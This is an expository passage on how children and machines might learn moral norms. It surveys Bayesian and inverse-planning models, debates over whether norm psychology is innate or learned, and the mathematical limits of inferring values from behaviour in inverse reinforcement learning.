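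Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested whether people form overhypotheses about rules. In their first study, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome, and others learned three rules against allowing one. When both groups learned a new rule, the second group was more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In the last study, participants who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

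Ayars and Nichols argue that people may have acquired their bias for act-based rules in the same way, since most rules they encounter are act-based. The studies show that experience can change the bias, but not that experience created it, because an innate bias could also change with experience. Participants may also have assumed that rules in the same experiment would resemble one another, without changing what they expect of rules elsewhere.

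A hierarchical model still needs starting assumptions. The child with the eight rules assumed that every share was equally likely and that the ninth rule was the same kind of rule as the other eight. A child who sorted rules into games, meals and manners, and learned about each separately, would need more examples. But the assumptions in a hierarchical model are more abstract, and a few of them can support learning about many different rules.

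### Reading an intention from a movement

Before a learner can treat an action as an example of a rule, it has to work out what the person was trying to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model this as planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer sees the actions and asks which goal would have made them a sensible plan:

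P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood comes from assuming that people are roughly efficient. Each step towards a goal carries a penalty that depends on its length, and standing still carries the same penalty as a straight step. The agent usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty but sometimes makes mistakes, and an adjustable number sets how often.

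To test the model, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. Each animation paused partway through, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each of three marked spots. In one set, goals A and B lay beyond a wall, and the dot walked round the end of it. When the wall was solid, participants thought A and B about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, they began to doubt early on that the dot was going to B, because it could have taken a short cut there through the gap.

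The researchers compared four versions of the model. In the first, the agent had a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal could change along the way, and in the third, the agent could make a detour to reach a smaller goal first. The fourth and simplest version used only the dot's most recent move. The version with changeable goals matched people's ratings best.

The same reasoning applies to the adult with the suction head. Suppose that someone who only wants the block in the gutter would tip the board nine times out of ten and use the suction head otherwise, while someone who also cares about using the suction head would use it every time. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing the adult use the suction head once raises the probability of the second to 10/11, or about 0.91. An inefficient action is evidence that the way of doing it matters to the person, but it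 doesn't show whether the adult is following a rule or just enjoys using suction heads.

The naive utility calculus, proposed by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues in 2016, applies similar reasoning to how much people want things. Its central assumption, as Liu and Spelke (2016) describe it, is that people act to gain the most reward for the least cost, given what they believe. Someone who climbs on a chair for a red cup when a blue one is within reach must prefer the red cup by enough to justify the climb. Taking the blue cup wouldn't show which one they prefer, because it is also easier to reach.

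Infants also track other people's goals and costs, but according to Liu (2021), it is still an open question whether they combine these in a single theory of how people act, as the models do.

Any action also has many effects, and an observer must decide which ones the person intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) propose that observers have a prior for good intentions, so when an act has both a good and a bad effect, they tend to assume the good one was intended. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extend inverse planning to goals concerning others, such as helping another character up a hill or keeping it down. None of these models requires a concept of obligation.

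### How much other people's welfare counts

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, apply inverse planning to moral choices. Their model assumes that people care about the welfare of others to different degrees, and that an observer can work out these degrees from what people give up for one another. A person's utility, the quantity that person tries to increase, is

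(1 − g) × own welfare + g × (the welfare of each other person × that person's weight, added up)

where g runs from 0, for somebody completely selfish, to 1.

Suppose a woman gives up two units of her own welfare so that her nephew gains three. If she chose consistently, she values each unit of his welfare at two-thirds or more of a unit of her own. If she then refuses the same trade for a stranger, she values the stranger's welfare at less than that. In the model, people also make some choices by mistake, so a single choice makes some valuations more likely but doesn't rule out the others.

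Learning a separate weight for every pair of people would take a lot of evidence. A society of 20 has 380 such weights, since each person may value each of the other 19 differently. The model needs less evidence because it bases the weights on six kinds of relationship: to oneself, to relatives, to members of one's own group, to people in general, to people with whom one exchanges favours, and to members of a wider cooperative community. An observer who has learned how much the woman values her relatives can predict how she will treat a newborn niece.

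The model is also hierarchical. It assumes that members of a group tend to have similar values, so observing some members shows roughly what to expect of the rest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its relatives and its own group. Its estimates of those people's values quickly became accurate, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain.

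The simulation used 500 decisions, only about 25 per person, but that is still much more evidence than a child has in a protest experiment. It shows only that the model can recover values from people who behave exactly as the model assumes. The paper contains no new data from children.

The model defines a group's norm as its average weights, but an average only describes what is typical of the group. The learner can observe people's judgments of what is appropriate as well as their choices. These judgments could reveal what people think others ought to do, but the model treats them as the same kind of evidence as choices.

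Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also propose two ways learners come to hold values themselves. Learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about, as a child might with a parent. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about particular people, so someone who becomes fond of one outsider may start to value the whole group more. The second process could explain, as copying alone cannot, how a generation comes to care about people its parents ignored.

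In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) later used a model of this kind to learn from people's judgments about what self-driving cars should do.

### The biases these models need

Between them, the models rely on four biases:

- Agents have goals. Without this assumption, the dot in the maze is only a moving dot.
- Actions are efficient. A detour reveals something about a person's aims only if the learner expects people to take the short way.
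- Examples are informatively sampled. Four Glerks in a row, or two barns on a list, mean little if the speaker chose them for no reason.
- Rules are general. The size principle by itself would shrink every rule to the cases already seen.

Only the last of the four is specifically about rules. The other three are domain-general, since they also help a child learn words or guess where somebody is going. A hierarchical learner could learn from experience to expect rules to be general, but the models cannot show whether children learn this expectation or inherit it.

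The programmers also supplied the list of possible rules. The learner on the island already distinguishes Hibbles from Glerks, and Nichols's learner already has the concepts of an act, a cause and an intention. Without these, the correct rule would not be on either learner's list.

More importantly, these models leave out the remarkable step that three-year-olds take, which is inferring that a rule exists at all. Partington's participants heard the words "This is against the rule", so they only had to work out what the rule was. Inverse planning can show that the suction head mattered to the adult, but to infer a norm, a model would also need the hypothesis "people here ought to do it this way", which some artificial agents that learn norms include. To match the children who protested after a single action, the model would have to give that hypothesis a high prior.

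### Can Bayesian models fit anything?

Critics often object that Bayesian models can fit almost any data. A researcher who can choose the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods after seeing the results will usually find a combination that fits. The explanation of act-based rules is open to this criticism, because one example can be weak or strong evidence depending on how the researcher counts possible violations.

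Partington and colleagues' model is less flexible, and it makes predictions that can fail. They conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way from a prior that favours inclusive rules. If so, the same prior should explain the adults' answers whatever the size of the violators' group, but the prior for the general rule that fits their answers is more than 99% when the violators came from a 20% minority, 91% when the groups were equal, and 69% when the violators came from an 80% majority. The adults had been told nothing that would justify such different priors.

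The data better fit a simple alternative in which three in ten adults ignored the groups and took the rule to ban ribbons for everyone, while the rest were unbiased Bayesian learners. Together they would apply the rule to the other group 30%, 34% and 50% of the time, close to the observed 28%, 39% and 48%. Most adults would then have no inclusive bias.

This explanation also came after the results, so it needs its own test. Each participant learned two rules, one about ribbons and one about hats. If some people ignore groups, the same people should give inclusive answers both times, even when the violators come from a small minority. If everyone has the same bias and answers with some randomness, each person's two answers should be largely unrelated.

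Comparing rival models on the same data, as Baker and colleagues did, also partly answers the objection. Their models could have matched people's ratings less well than the version that considered only the dot's last move. But the researchers chose the adjustable numbers that best fitted those ratings, so a good match is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

The most convincing way to test these models is to change people's priors and see whether their conclusions change as predicted. Ayars and Nichols did this by teaching participants different rules beforehand, and their conclusions shifted in the predicted direction. A stricter test would also predict the size of the shift. No one has run a comparable test of the commonsense moral theory with children, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe its mathematical details as provisional.

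Even a model that passed such tests would describe only what a learner concludes from given evidence, not how a brain or machine reaches that conclusion. A child could behave like the learner on the island without multiplying probabilities, and a neural network might do so without anyone having written a prior into it.

May suggests that AI systems could in turn provide evidence about Nichols's account. If they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might count against it. The test would be fair only if the systems had the concepts that Nichols's learner starts with. Without those concepts, they might fail even if his account of the learning is right.

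## What children see and hear, and whether their biases are inherited or learned

The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet after a single demonstration behaved as if they already expected there to be a right way to do things. They may have inherited that expectation or learned it in three years of living with other people. The usual argument for inheritance is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this kind of argument famous in the 1960s, when he argued that children know more about grammar than the speech around them could teach.

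### The argument and the evidence it needs

For norms, the argument runs as follows:

1. By a certain age, children know X, for example that some actions are wrong and not just unusual.
2. Their experience up to that age does not contain enough information to teach them X.
3. Therefore children inherit X, or something that leads them to X.

To show that children understand norms, researchers need a test that separates this understanding from something simpler. Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude, mostly from protest experiments, that children have a robust understanding of norms by the age of two or three. But in *The early development of the normative mind*, Paulus and Schmidt describe a 2017 experiment by Shtulman and Phillips in which preschoolers judged physically unlikely events to be immoral and immoral acts to be impossible. If preschoolers still confuse "wrong" with "doesn't happen", there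 is less early understanding of norms for inheritance to explain.

Showing that children's experience is too poor to teach them something requires a record of what they see and hear, and an account of what a learner could learn from it. Pullum and Scholz complained in 2002 that even in linguistics the argument still had no good example. Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues offered one in 2003. Eighteen-month-olds saw a yellow bottle, heard somebody name it, and were then asked whether they could see "another one". They seemed to take "one" to mean "yellow bottle" and not just "bottle". In recordings of parents' speech, sentences that could have taught them this were extremely rare.

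Regier and Gahl replied in 2004 that a learner who follows the size principle wouldn't need such sentences. If "one" could mean any bottle, parents would sometimes use it when the next bottle was blue. If they never do so over many uses, that is evidence that "one" has a narrower meaning. The same recordings can therefore contain enough evidence for one kind of learner but not for another.

Children might inherit a better memory than other animals or a keen interest in faces, and either could help them learn a norm from evidence that would be insufficient for another animal. To show that children inherit something specifically for norms, researchers have to rule out general advantages like these.

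### The case for an inherited norm system

Nativists about norms think children do inherit something specific. In the model Sripada and Stich first published in 2006, children inherit machinery for learning norms, not the norms themselves. One mechanism picks up signs of a norm in the community, works out its content and passes the result to a second mechanism. The second stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates the person to comply and to punish. The learning is automatic and people can't switch it off, although it may fade after adolescence. According to *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022), such accounts usually also include rules of thumb about whom to learn from, such as preferring people of high status.

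Sripada and Stich argue that this machinery would explain why every known society has norms, including isolated ones, and why almost every child learns the local ones. They cite a comparison of an Illinois neighbourhood with the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, in which most of the differences between the two communities' moral norms were present by age seven.

They doubt that any particular norm is innate, because even the most widespread ones have exceptions. In Roman Egypt, for instance, brothers and sisters married openly. But they think the mind may favour some norms over others. Nichols compared sixteenth-century etiquette manuals from northern Europe with modern manners and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived than other rules. Disgust could have this effect even if it did not evolve for learning etiquette.

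They come closest to a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument when discussing punishment. Adults tell children the rules but seldom tell them to get angry at people who break them, yet children get angry anyway. A child who learns that hitting babies is wrong doesn't also have to be taught to disapprove of people who do it.

In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), the legal scholar John Mikhail models moral psychology on Chomsky's universal grammar, the knowledge of language that Chomsky thinks all children are born with. His best-known evidence comes from stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person, but not to push a man in front of it to stop it. Mikhail thinks they are unconsciously applying the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means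 to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect.

To apply that doctrine, a person has to sort the parts of an action into ends, means and side effects, and recognise which of them would normally count as a wrong such as battery. Few parents teach their children to do this, and most couldn't state the doctrine themselves. Mikhail concludes that people are born with a moral grammar. In *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, Mahlmann (2023) builds a similar theory around principles of justice, care for others and respect for human beings.

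Mikhail's argument is strongest on how complex people's knowledge is and weakest on when they acquire it. He found the same pattern in children aged 8 to 12, but children that age have already had years of arguments about who did what on purpose. Telling means from side effects is also useful in any kind of planning, so even an inborn ability to do it needn't be a moral one. In *Is Morality Innate* (2007), the philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts that the idea of an innate morality has become popular among psychologists and evolutionary theorists, but he finds the evidence unpersuasive.

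### The record of what adults say and do

The nativist case depends on what children's experience leaves out, and several records of that experience suggest that it leaves out less than one might think. Sripada and Stich themselves cite Carolyn Pope Edwards, who analysed everyday rule-breaking by toddlers in a class in Poughkeepsie, New York, and by children in a community of Luo speakers in southern Kenya. In both places, children frequently received explicit instruction, commands and threats, often repeatedly.

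In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), the psychologist Martin Hoffman drew on earlier home observations of American families to estimate that parents of children aged two to ten try to change their child's behaviour every six to nine minutes. That is about 50 times a day, or more than 15,000 times a year. Many of these attempts must be one-off requests, such as "put your coat on", that teach no general rule. But if even one in ten involves a norm, a child has experienced well over a thousand attempts to teach norms by the third birthday.

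Judith Smetana's 1989 observational study of two- and three-year-olds at home is one of several to find that adults respond differently to different offences. When a child hits somebody or grabs a toy, adults tend to talk about the effect on the other child, who often protests too. When a child breaks a convention, such as a rule about table manners, adults are more likely to give an order or complain about the mess. A child could use this difference to learn that moral rules differ from conventions, without inheriting the distinction.

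Judy Dunn and Penny Munn observed 43 second-born children in England during disputes with their mothers and siblings at 18, 24 and 36 months. As the children grew older, they increasingly gave reasons for their side. Younger siblings may be unusually well placed to learn about rules because they can also watch an older child being told off.

There is less evidence on moral words. Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensitivity in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched two children's recorded conversations for words such as "good", "bad" and "wrong", and found that both children used them to judge people and actions in the preschool years. Two children are too few to show what is typical, and such recordings capture only a small part of what a child hears.

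Adults also reveal attitudes they aren't trying to teach. In one study that Heyes cites, Western parents looked at a picture book with their children and explained why its characters should help others and not harm them. They mentioned fairness more often when the characters belonged to the same group. A child could learn from this that fairness is mainly for one's own people, a lesson few of the parents would have endorsed. Grammar can also reveal attitudes. In an experiment that Paulus and Schmidt describe, preschoolers could already distinguish the general "you", as in "you wash your hands before dinner", from "you" meaning the person addressed.

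Most of these records come from Western families who talk to their children a great deal. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia et al., 2019) found that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, people spend less than a minute per daylight hour talking to any one child under four. If Tsimane children learn local norms as early as American children do, direct instruction can't be essential, and they must either learn by watching and overhearing or need less evidence than the American records suggest. The cross-cultural experiments described earlier don't settle whether Tsimane children learn norms that early.

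The records considerably weaken the argument as it applies to punishment. A toddler whom adults scold several times an hour has plenty of examples of how people treat someone who breaks a rule, even if nobody ever says "be angry with rule-breakers". The records are less decisive about why children infer a norm from a single action. To know whether experience could teach them to do this, researchers would have to count how often an adult's deliberate action follows a convention and how often it is a whim, which records of scolding don't show.

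### Heyes's alternative

Heyes thinks that children start with general learning abilities and acquire the norm-specific part of their psychology from other people. A toddler who gets a smile for handing over a toy becomes more likely to share again. She may also learn by watching another child share and get a hug. After enough repetitions, sharing itself becomes pleasant, and the child does it even when nobody is there to smile. Rats and birds learn in similar ways, and this kind of learning doesn't require a concept of a rule.

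On this account, children later learn to think explicitly about what people expect, allow and forbid. They build this skill from general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through years of conversation with adults and other children. Heyes calls it a cognitive gadget and compares it to reading, a specialised skill that many people come to use automatically but that is too recent to have evolved genetically. In her view, humans do inherit some advantages over other apes, including better memory, more attention to faces and voices, and a stronger response to social rewards, but none of these is specifically for norms.

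Attention to faces and concern for approval are still inductive biases, because a learner who has them will draw different conclusions from the same scene than one who has neither. Heyes rejects a bias specific to norms, but she does not think children start without biases.

Brain imaging gives her account some support. When adults rate the attractiveness of a face and then learn that others agree with them, their brains' reward systems respond much as they do to food or money. This makes it plausible that people learn norms through ordinary reward, but a specialised mechanism could still detect the norm and then use the ordinary reward system to motivate compliance.

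### The poverty-wealth test

Heyes also proposes a test to decide between the theories, which she calls the poverty-wealth scheme. Researchers ask whether children's surroundings contain too little information to explain an ability (poverty) or at least enough (wealth). Poverty indicates genetic inheritance. If there is wealth and the ability varies with what children could find out by themselves, they probably learned it individually. If it varies with what the people around them know and say, they probably acquired it from their culture. Researchers can look for this variation across ages, people in one society, societies, or species.

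The early appearance of a bias is, by itself, weak evidence that the bias is inherited. Three-year-olds protest when someone breaks a norm, but this supports inheritance only if researchers also show that the children had no opportunity to learn to protest. Universality is also weak evidence by itself, because all societies face similar problems of cooperation, and people with the same general abilities may have found similar solutions.

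Her evidence that explicit thinking about norms is cultural includes the following findings:

- In Western families, parents who use more verbs such as "must" and "should" have children who use more of them.
- Children in China favour people they have seen helping others by the age of three, while children in Germany do so by five.
- Six-year-olds usually miss the moral of a story but can find it when they explain the story to an adult.

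The first finding is weaker than it looks, because parents also pass on their genes, and talkative parents may have talkative children for genetic reasons. Paulus and Schmidt report a similar link between parents' cultural values and how bicultural three-year-olds reacted when someone broke the rules of a game, and it has the same weakness. Comparing adopted children with their birth parents and adoptive parents would help separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. The Chinese and German children may differ in many ways besides how adults talk to them. The story finding comes closest to an experiment, but it concerns learning to find a moral, which is very different from learning that norms exist.

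### Replies from the other side

One objection is that a skill this important wouldn't have remained cultural for long. If children who needed less teaching did better, natural selection should have favoured them until the skill became inborn, a process biologists call genetic assimilation. Heyes answers with the fear of snakes, long a favourite example of an inborn way of learning. Snakes do grab people's attention, but people then learn and unlearn the fear in the same way as a fear of flowers. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice, not how they learn from it. This is a reasonable answer, but a few such cases can't show how evolution affected the learning of norms.

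Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept many of her criticisms of nativism but think she credits children with inheriting too little. They propose a middle position, in which children inherit an ability and a motivation to share goals and act together with others. No other species has this to the same degree, but it also serves purposes unrelated to norms. A child who understands that "we" are doing something can then understand that there is a right way for us to do it. Schmidt and colleagues point out that many protest experiments controlled for how familiar an action was and varied whether it broke a rule. A child who only wanted familiar events back should not care whether a rule was broken.

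In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2022) praises this research but objects to how it tests its theory. Typically, the theory predicts that children will protest in one condition and not in another, and they do. This result supports the theory over a rival only if the rival predicted something else, and researchers have rarely designed experiments with a specific rival in mind. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to her own account, since nobody had run the experiments she proposed.

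The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that there is a gadget, because people may think about norms the same way they think about everything else. Heyes concedes that he may be right, and that her theory needs to say much more about how language helps children think in terms of norms. By her count, no commentator challenged the poverty-wealth scheme, so the two sides seem to agree on what evidence would decide between them.

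### What Nichols keeps

Nichols is an empiricist about moral rules, but according to Heyes, he assumes that people inherit rich concepts of agent, intention and cause, and argues that they can acquire the rest through general learning. The experiments and models described earlier are his evidence that people could learn to prefer rules about acts, and to treat what nobody has forbidden as allowed.

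Nichols's view is closer to Mikhail's than their labels suggest. Both think children can represent an action in terms of what somebody intended and caused. Mikhail adds that children inherit moral principles, while Nichols argues that the size principle and ordinary experience make inherited principles unnecessary.

A nativist can reply that Nichols's learner already considers the hypothesis that something is forbidden, and ask where the idea of "forbidden" came from. Children might learn it from hearing "no" and "you mustn't" thousands of times. But a learner with no notion of obligation might take these words only as predictions of what an adult is about to do. No experiment so far shows how a child gets from predicting what adults will do to understanding what one ought to do, and the dispute over whether children's biases are inherited is now largely about that step.

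### Words heard and words read

Language models let us compare a child's evidence with that of a very different learner. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families for an hour a month and estimated in 1995 that by age four, children in the poorest families have heard about 13 million words and children in professional families about 45 million. Both figures are extrapolations from small samples, but they fall within the range that Griffiths and colleagues give for a person learning a language.

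*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated that the models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. The gap has grown since. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about a million tokens for every word heard by a child who has heard 30 million by the time school starts.

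The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much text a language model needs. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. The best entry in the first year did better on tests of grammar than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, models trained with more computation tended to score higher, and no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. The winning model scored much closer to chance on questions about everyday physical and social facts than on questions about grammar.

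A network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, if it trains on them many times. But norms may be more like everyday facts, which people often don't state because everyone present can see them.

### What a word count leaves out

Children see what is happening when somebody speaks. A child holding a spoon upside down can tell what "Not like that!" refers to, which would be unclear from the words alone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a child's brain has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual information by the age of four, which is roughly the size of the text used to train Qwen3. Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment looks much like the next and most of what a child sees has nothing to do with norms. But the estimate shows that a child's total evidence isn't small.

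Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much a network could learn from this kind of evidence. They trained it on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with the words spoken at the time. It then picked the right picture out of four for about 62% of the words tested, compared with 25% for guessing. The words were mostly names of visible objects. Obligations aren't visible as objects are, although a camera does record who frowns at whom.

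Children can also test their guesses. A toddler who suspects that the rule is about throwing food can throw a piece of bread and watch her father's face. A network in pretraining can't choose which sentence comes next, and the people who wrote its text weren't responding to its mistakes. One well-timed reprimand may therefore teach a child as much as many sentences about manners teach a network. How many is unknown, so the ratio of a million to one doesn't measure how much better children are at learning norms.

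### Evolution as earlier training

Some researchers say the comparison is unfair to networks for another reason. A network typically starts with random connections, whereas a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If evolution counts as training, children have had far more training than any machine.

This is partly right, but evolution can't have passed on what it "learned" the way pretraining does. The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one, let alone a list of norms, and it must also specify the rest of the body. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this a genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four and so holding two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes. A network with 200 billion adjustable connections, stored at two bytes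 each, takes up 400 gigabytes.

Zador argues that many animals are born with complicated behaviour, such as the spider's ability to hunt, because their genes contain compact rules for wiring a brain. A readiness to look for norms might need only rules of this kind. The genome's limited size is therefore evidence against the inheritance of norms themselves, which Sripada and Stich doubt anyway, but not against the inheritance of a mechanism for learning them.

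Evolution resembles the engineers' work on a network at least as much as it resembles training. Engineers also try many designs and keep the ones that learn well, and nobody includes the text used to train the discarded networks in the final network's word count. Language models also get some of evolution's results indirectly, because whatever biases people inherit affect what they praise, complain about and apologise for in writing. A network can learn from that writing without sharing the biases. If Heyes is right, a network could learn a lot about norms this way, because children also get the norm-specific part of their psychology largely from what other people say. If Sripada and Stich are right, people have never needed to explain to each other how to infer a norm from an action, so text may leave that step out.

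## Mathematical results on inferring values from behaviour

Children need a bias, inherited or not, to learn what other people value, because watching how people act isn't enough by itself. Computer scientists have proved several versions of this limit for machines that use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The proofs concern what any observer could infer from behaviour, so they apply to children as well as machines.

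### The problem in symbols

To describe somebody's situation mathematically, researchers specify:

- the possible states s, such as being at home or at the bakery
- the possible actions a
- τ(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

A policy, π, gives the action a person takes in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, where a reward t steps away counts for γ<sup>t</sup> of its full value. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program observes π and searches for the reward function, R.

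Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every action a,

Σ τ(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards by following the policy. In words, the person's action must lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action would.

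Many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because all behaviour is then equally good. Any reward that passes will also pass if we double it.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Suppose a man walks to the corner every morning and from there to the bakery, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. He might get a reward of 10 for reaching the bakery and nothing for any other step. Or he might get 9 for reaching the corner and nothing for reaching the bakery, but lose 10 if he turns back at the corner and 1 if he stands there. In both cases the whole walk is worth 9 and every alternative is worth less, so he would behave the same way.

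The second reward comes from the first by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Φ can be almost any function of the state, and here it is 10 at the corner and 0 elsewhere. This ambiguity is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. A robot that fetched the man's bread would take the same route whichever reward it had inferred.

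Other ambiguities matter when circumstances change. Suppose a woman takes a bus that is late half the time. She might value arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at 0, or the other way round. The bus is worth 5 to her on average in both cases, so her choices would be the same. If the bus then starts running on time nine days out of ten, it is worth 9 to her in the first case and 1 in the second.

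Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this problem can be as bad as possible. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose any expected values for the available actions and find a reward that produces them while fitting all the old behaviour. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do for the woman on the bus.

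They also found that some kinds of data reveal much more than others. Suppose people compare two short sequences of events and choose the better one with a probability that depends on how much better it is:

P(choose B over A) = exp(βG<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (exp(βG<sub>A</sub>) + exp(βG<sub>B</sub>))

G is the total reward of a sequence, and β measures how reliably people choose the better one. If β is 1, people choose B 73% of the time when its total reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time when it is higher by 2. The frequency of their mistakes therefore shows how much they prefer B, whereas perfectly consistent choices would show only that they prefer it. With unlimited comparisons, an observer could recover the reward of every possible step. This is encouraging for systems that learn from human feedback, but it depends on people's mistakes following the formula exactly.

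Observers can also reduce the ambiguity by watching people in more than one situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can be enough, provided that people's choices are random in a known way. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can identify the reward exactly if they know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For instance, they might assume that doing nothing always has zero reward.

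All of these results assume that the observer knows what options the person had and what the person knew. Otherwise, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, the inferred reward can also reflect people's beliefs and constraints. If the woman on the bus has no car and the observer doesn't realise this, she will seem to prefer the bus to driving.

### Three explanations of a woman who takes the cake

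The results so far also assume that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both R and p.

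To illustrate, imagine a woman who takes the cake whenever someone offers her a choice of desserts. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | How she chooses | What an AI should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | +1 | Takes what she likes most | Offer more cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | Takes what she likes least | Keep cake away from her |
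| Creature of habit | 0 | Takes cake whatever she likes | Nothing |

Any reward can explain any policy, because we can pair the reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

Further observation can't settle whether a woman who chooses cake loves it or hates it. If she crosses town for cake and pays double for it, she may want it, or she may hate it and reliably choose what is worst for her. Asking her doesn't help either, because answering is another action. If she hated cake and were perfectly anti-rational, she would say she loves it whenever the truth might spare her from eating it. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, much as multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

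Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities of ordinary IRL, which often shrink as the observer sees more environments.

An AI that acts on the reward it infers from behaviour risks a large error. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the AI does, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

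### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most people would dismiss the cake-hater as far-fetched, and one might hope that a machine would do so too if it preferred simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any explanation consists of a planner and a reward, and one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the person's policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
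2. To get the creature of habit, take the program for the policy and add "ignore the reward". This is only slightly longer.
3. To get a perfectly rational person, define the reward as 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. This is also only slightly longer.
4. To reverse an explanation, add two minus signs.

The absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be. The explanation that the woman is fully rational may look sensible when it concerns only cake, but applied to her whole life, it implies that she never makes a mistake, and so that if she lost her keys, she wanted to lose them.

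A sensible explanation is that she wanted to keep her keys and forgot where she had put them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation is much longer, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the explanation would have to specify why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. But this part is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments rather than a proof.

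The conjecture could be false. If human brains contain something like wants and plans, the shortest program that produces the behaviour might also be one that describes those wants and plans. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Even a slight difference can matter, because a simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

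They have therefore proved that preferring simplicity comes with no guarantee, not that it always fails. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation remains a problem, because it differs from the sensible one by only a few symbols, and which is shorter could depend on the programming language.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the creature of habit is still among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations above, but one could build others that divide the complexity more evenly.

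Examining how a person reasons, as well as how they behave, might help us infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards will beat his, or she may want to flatter him and think he will win. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner. But working out what each part of the procedure stood for would also require assumptions.

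### No free lunch

The cake argument belongs to a family of results called no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. The best-known ones show that all learning methods are equally accurate on new cases if we average over every possible pattern in the world, treating each as equally likely.

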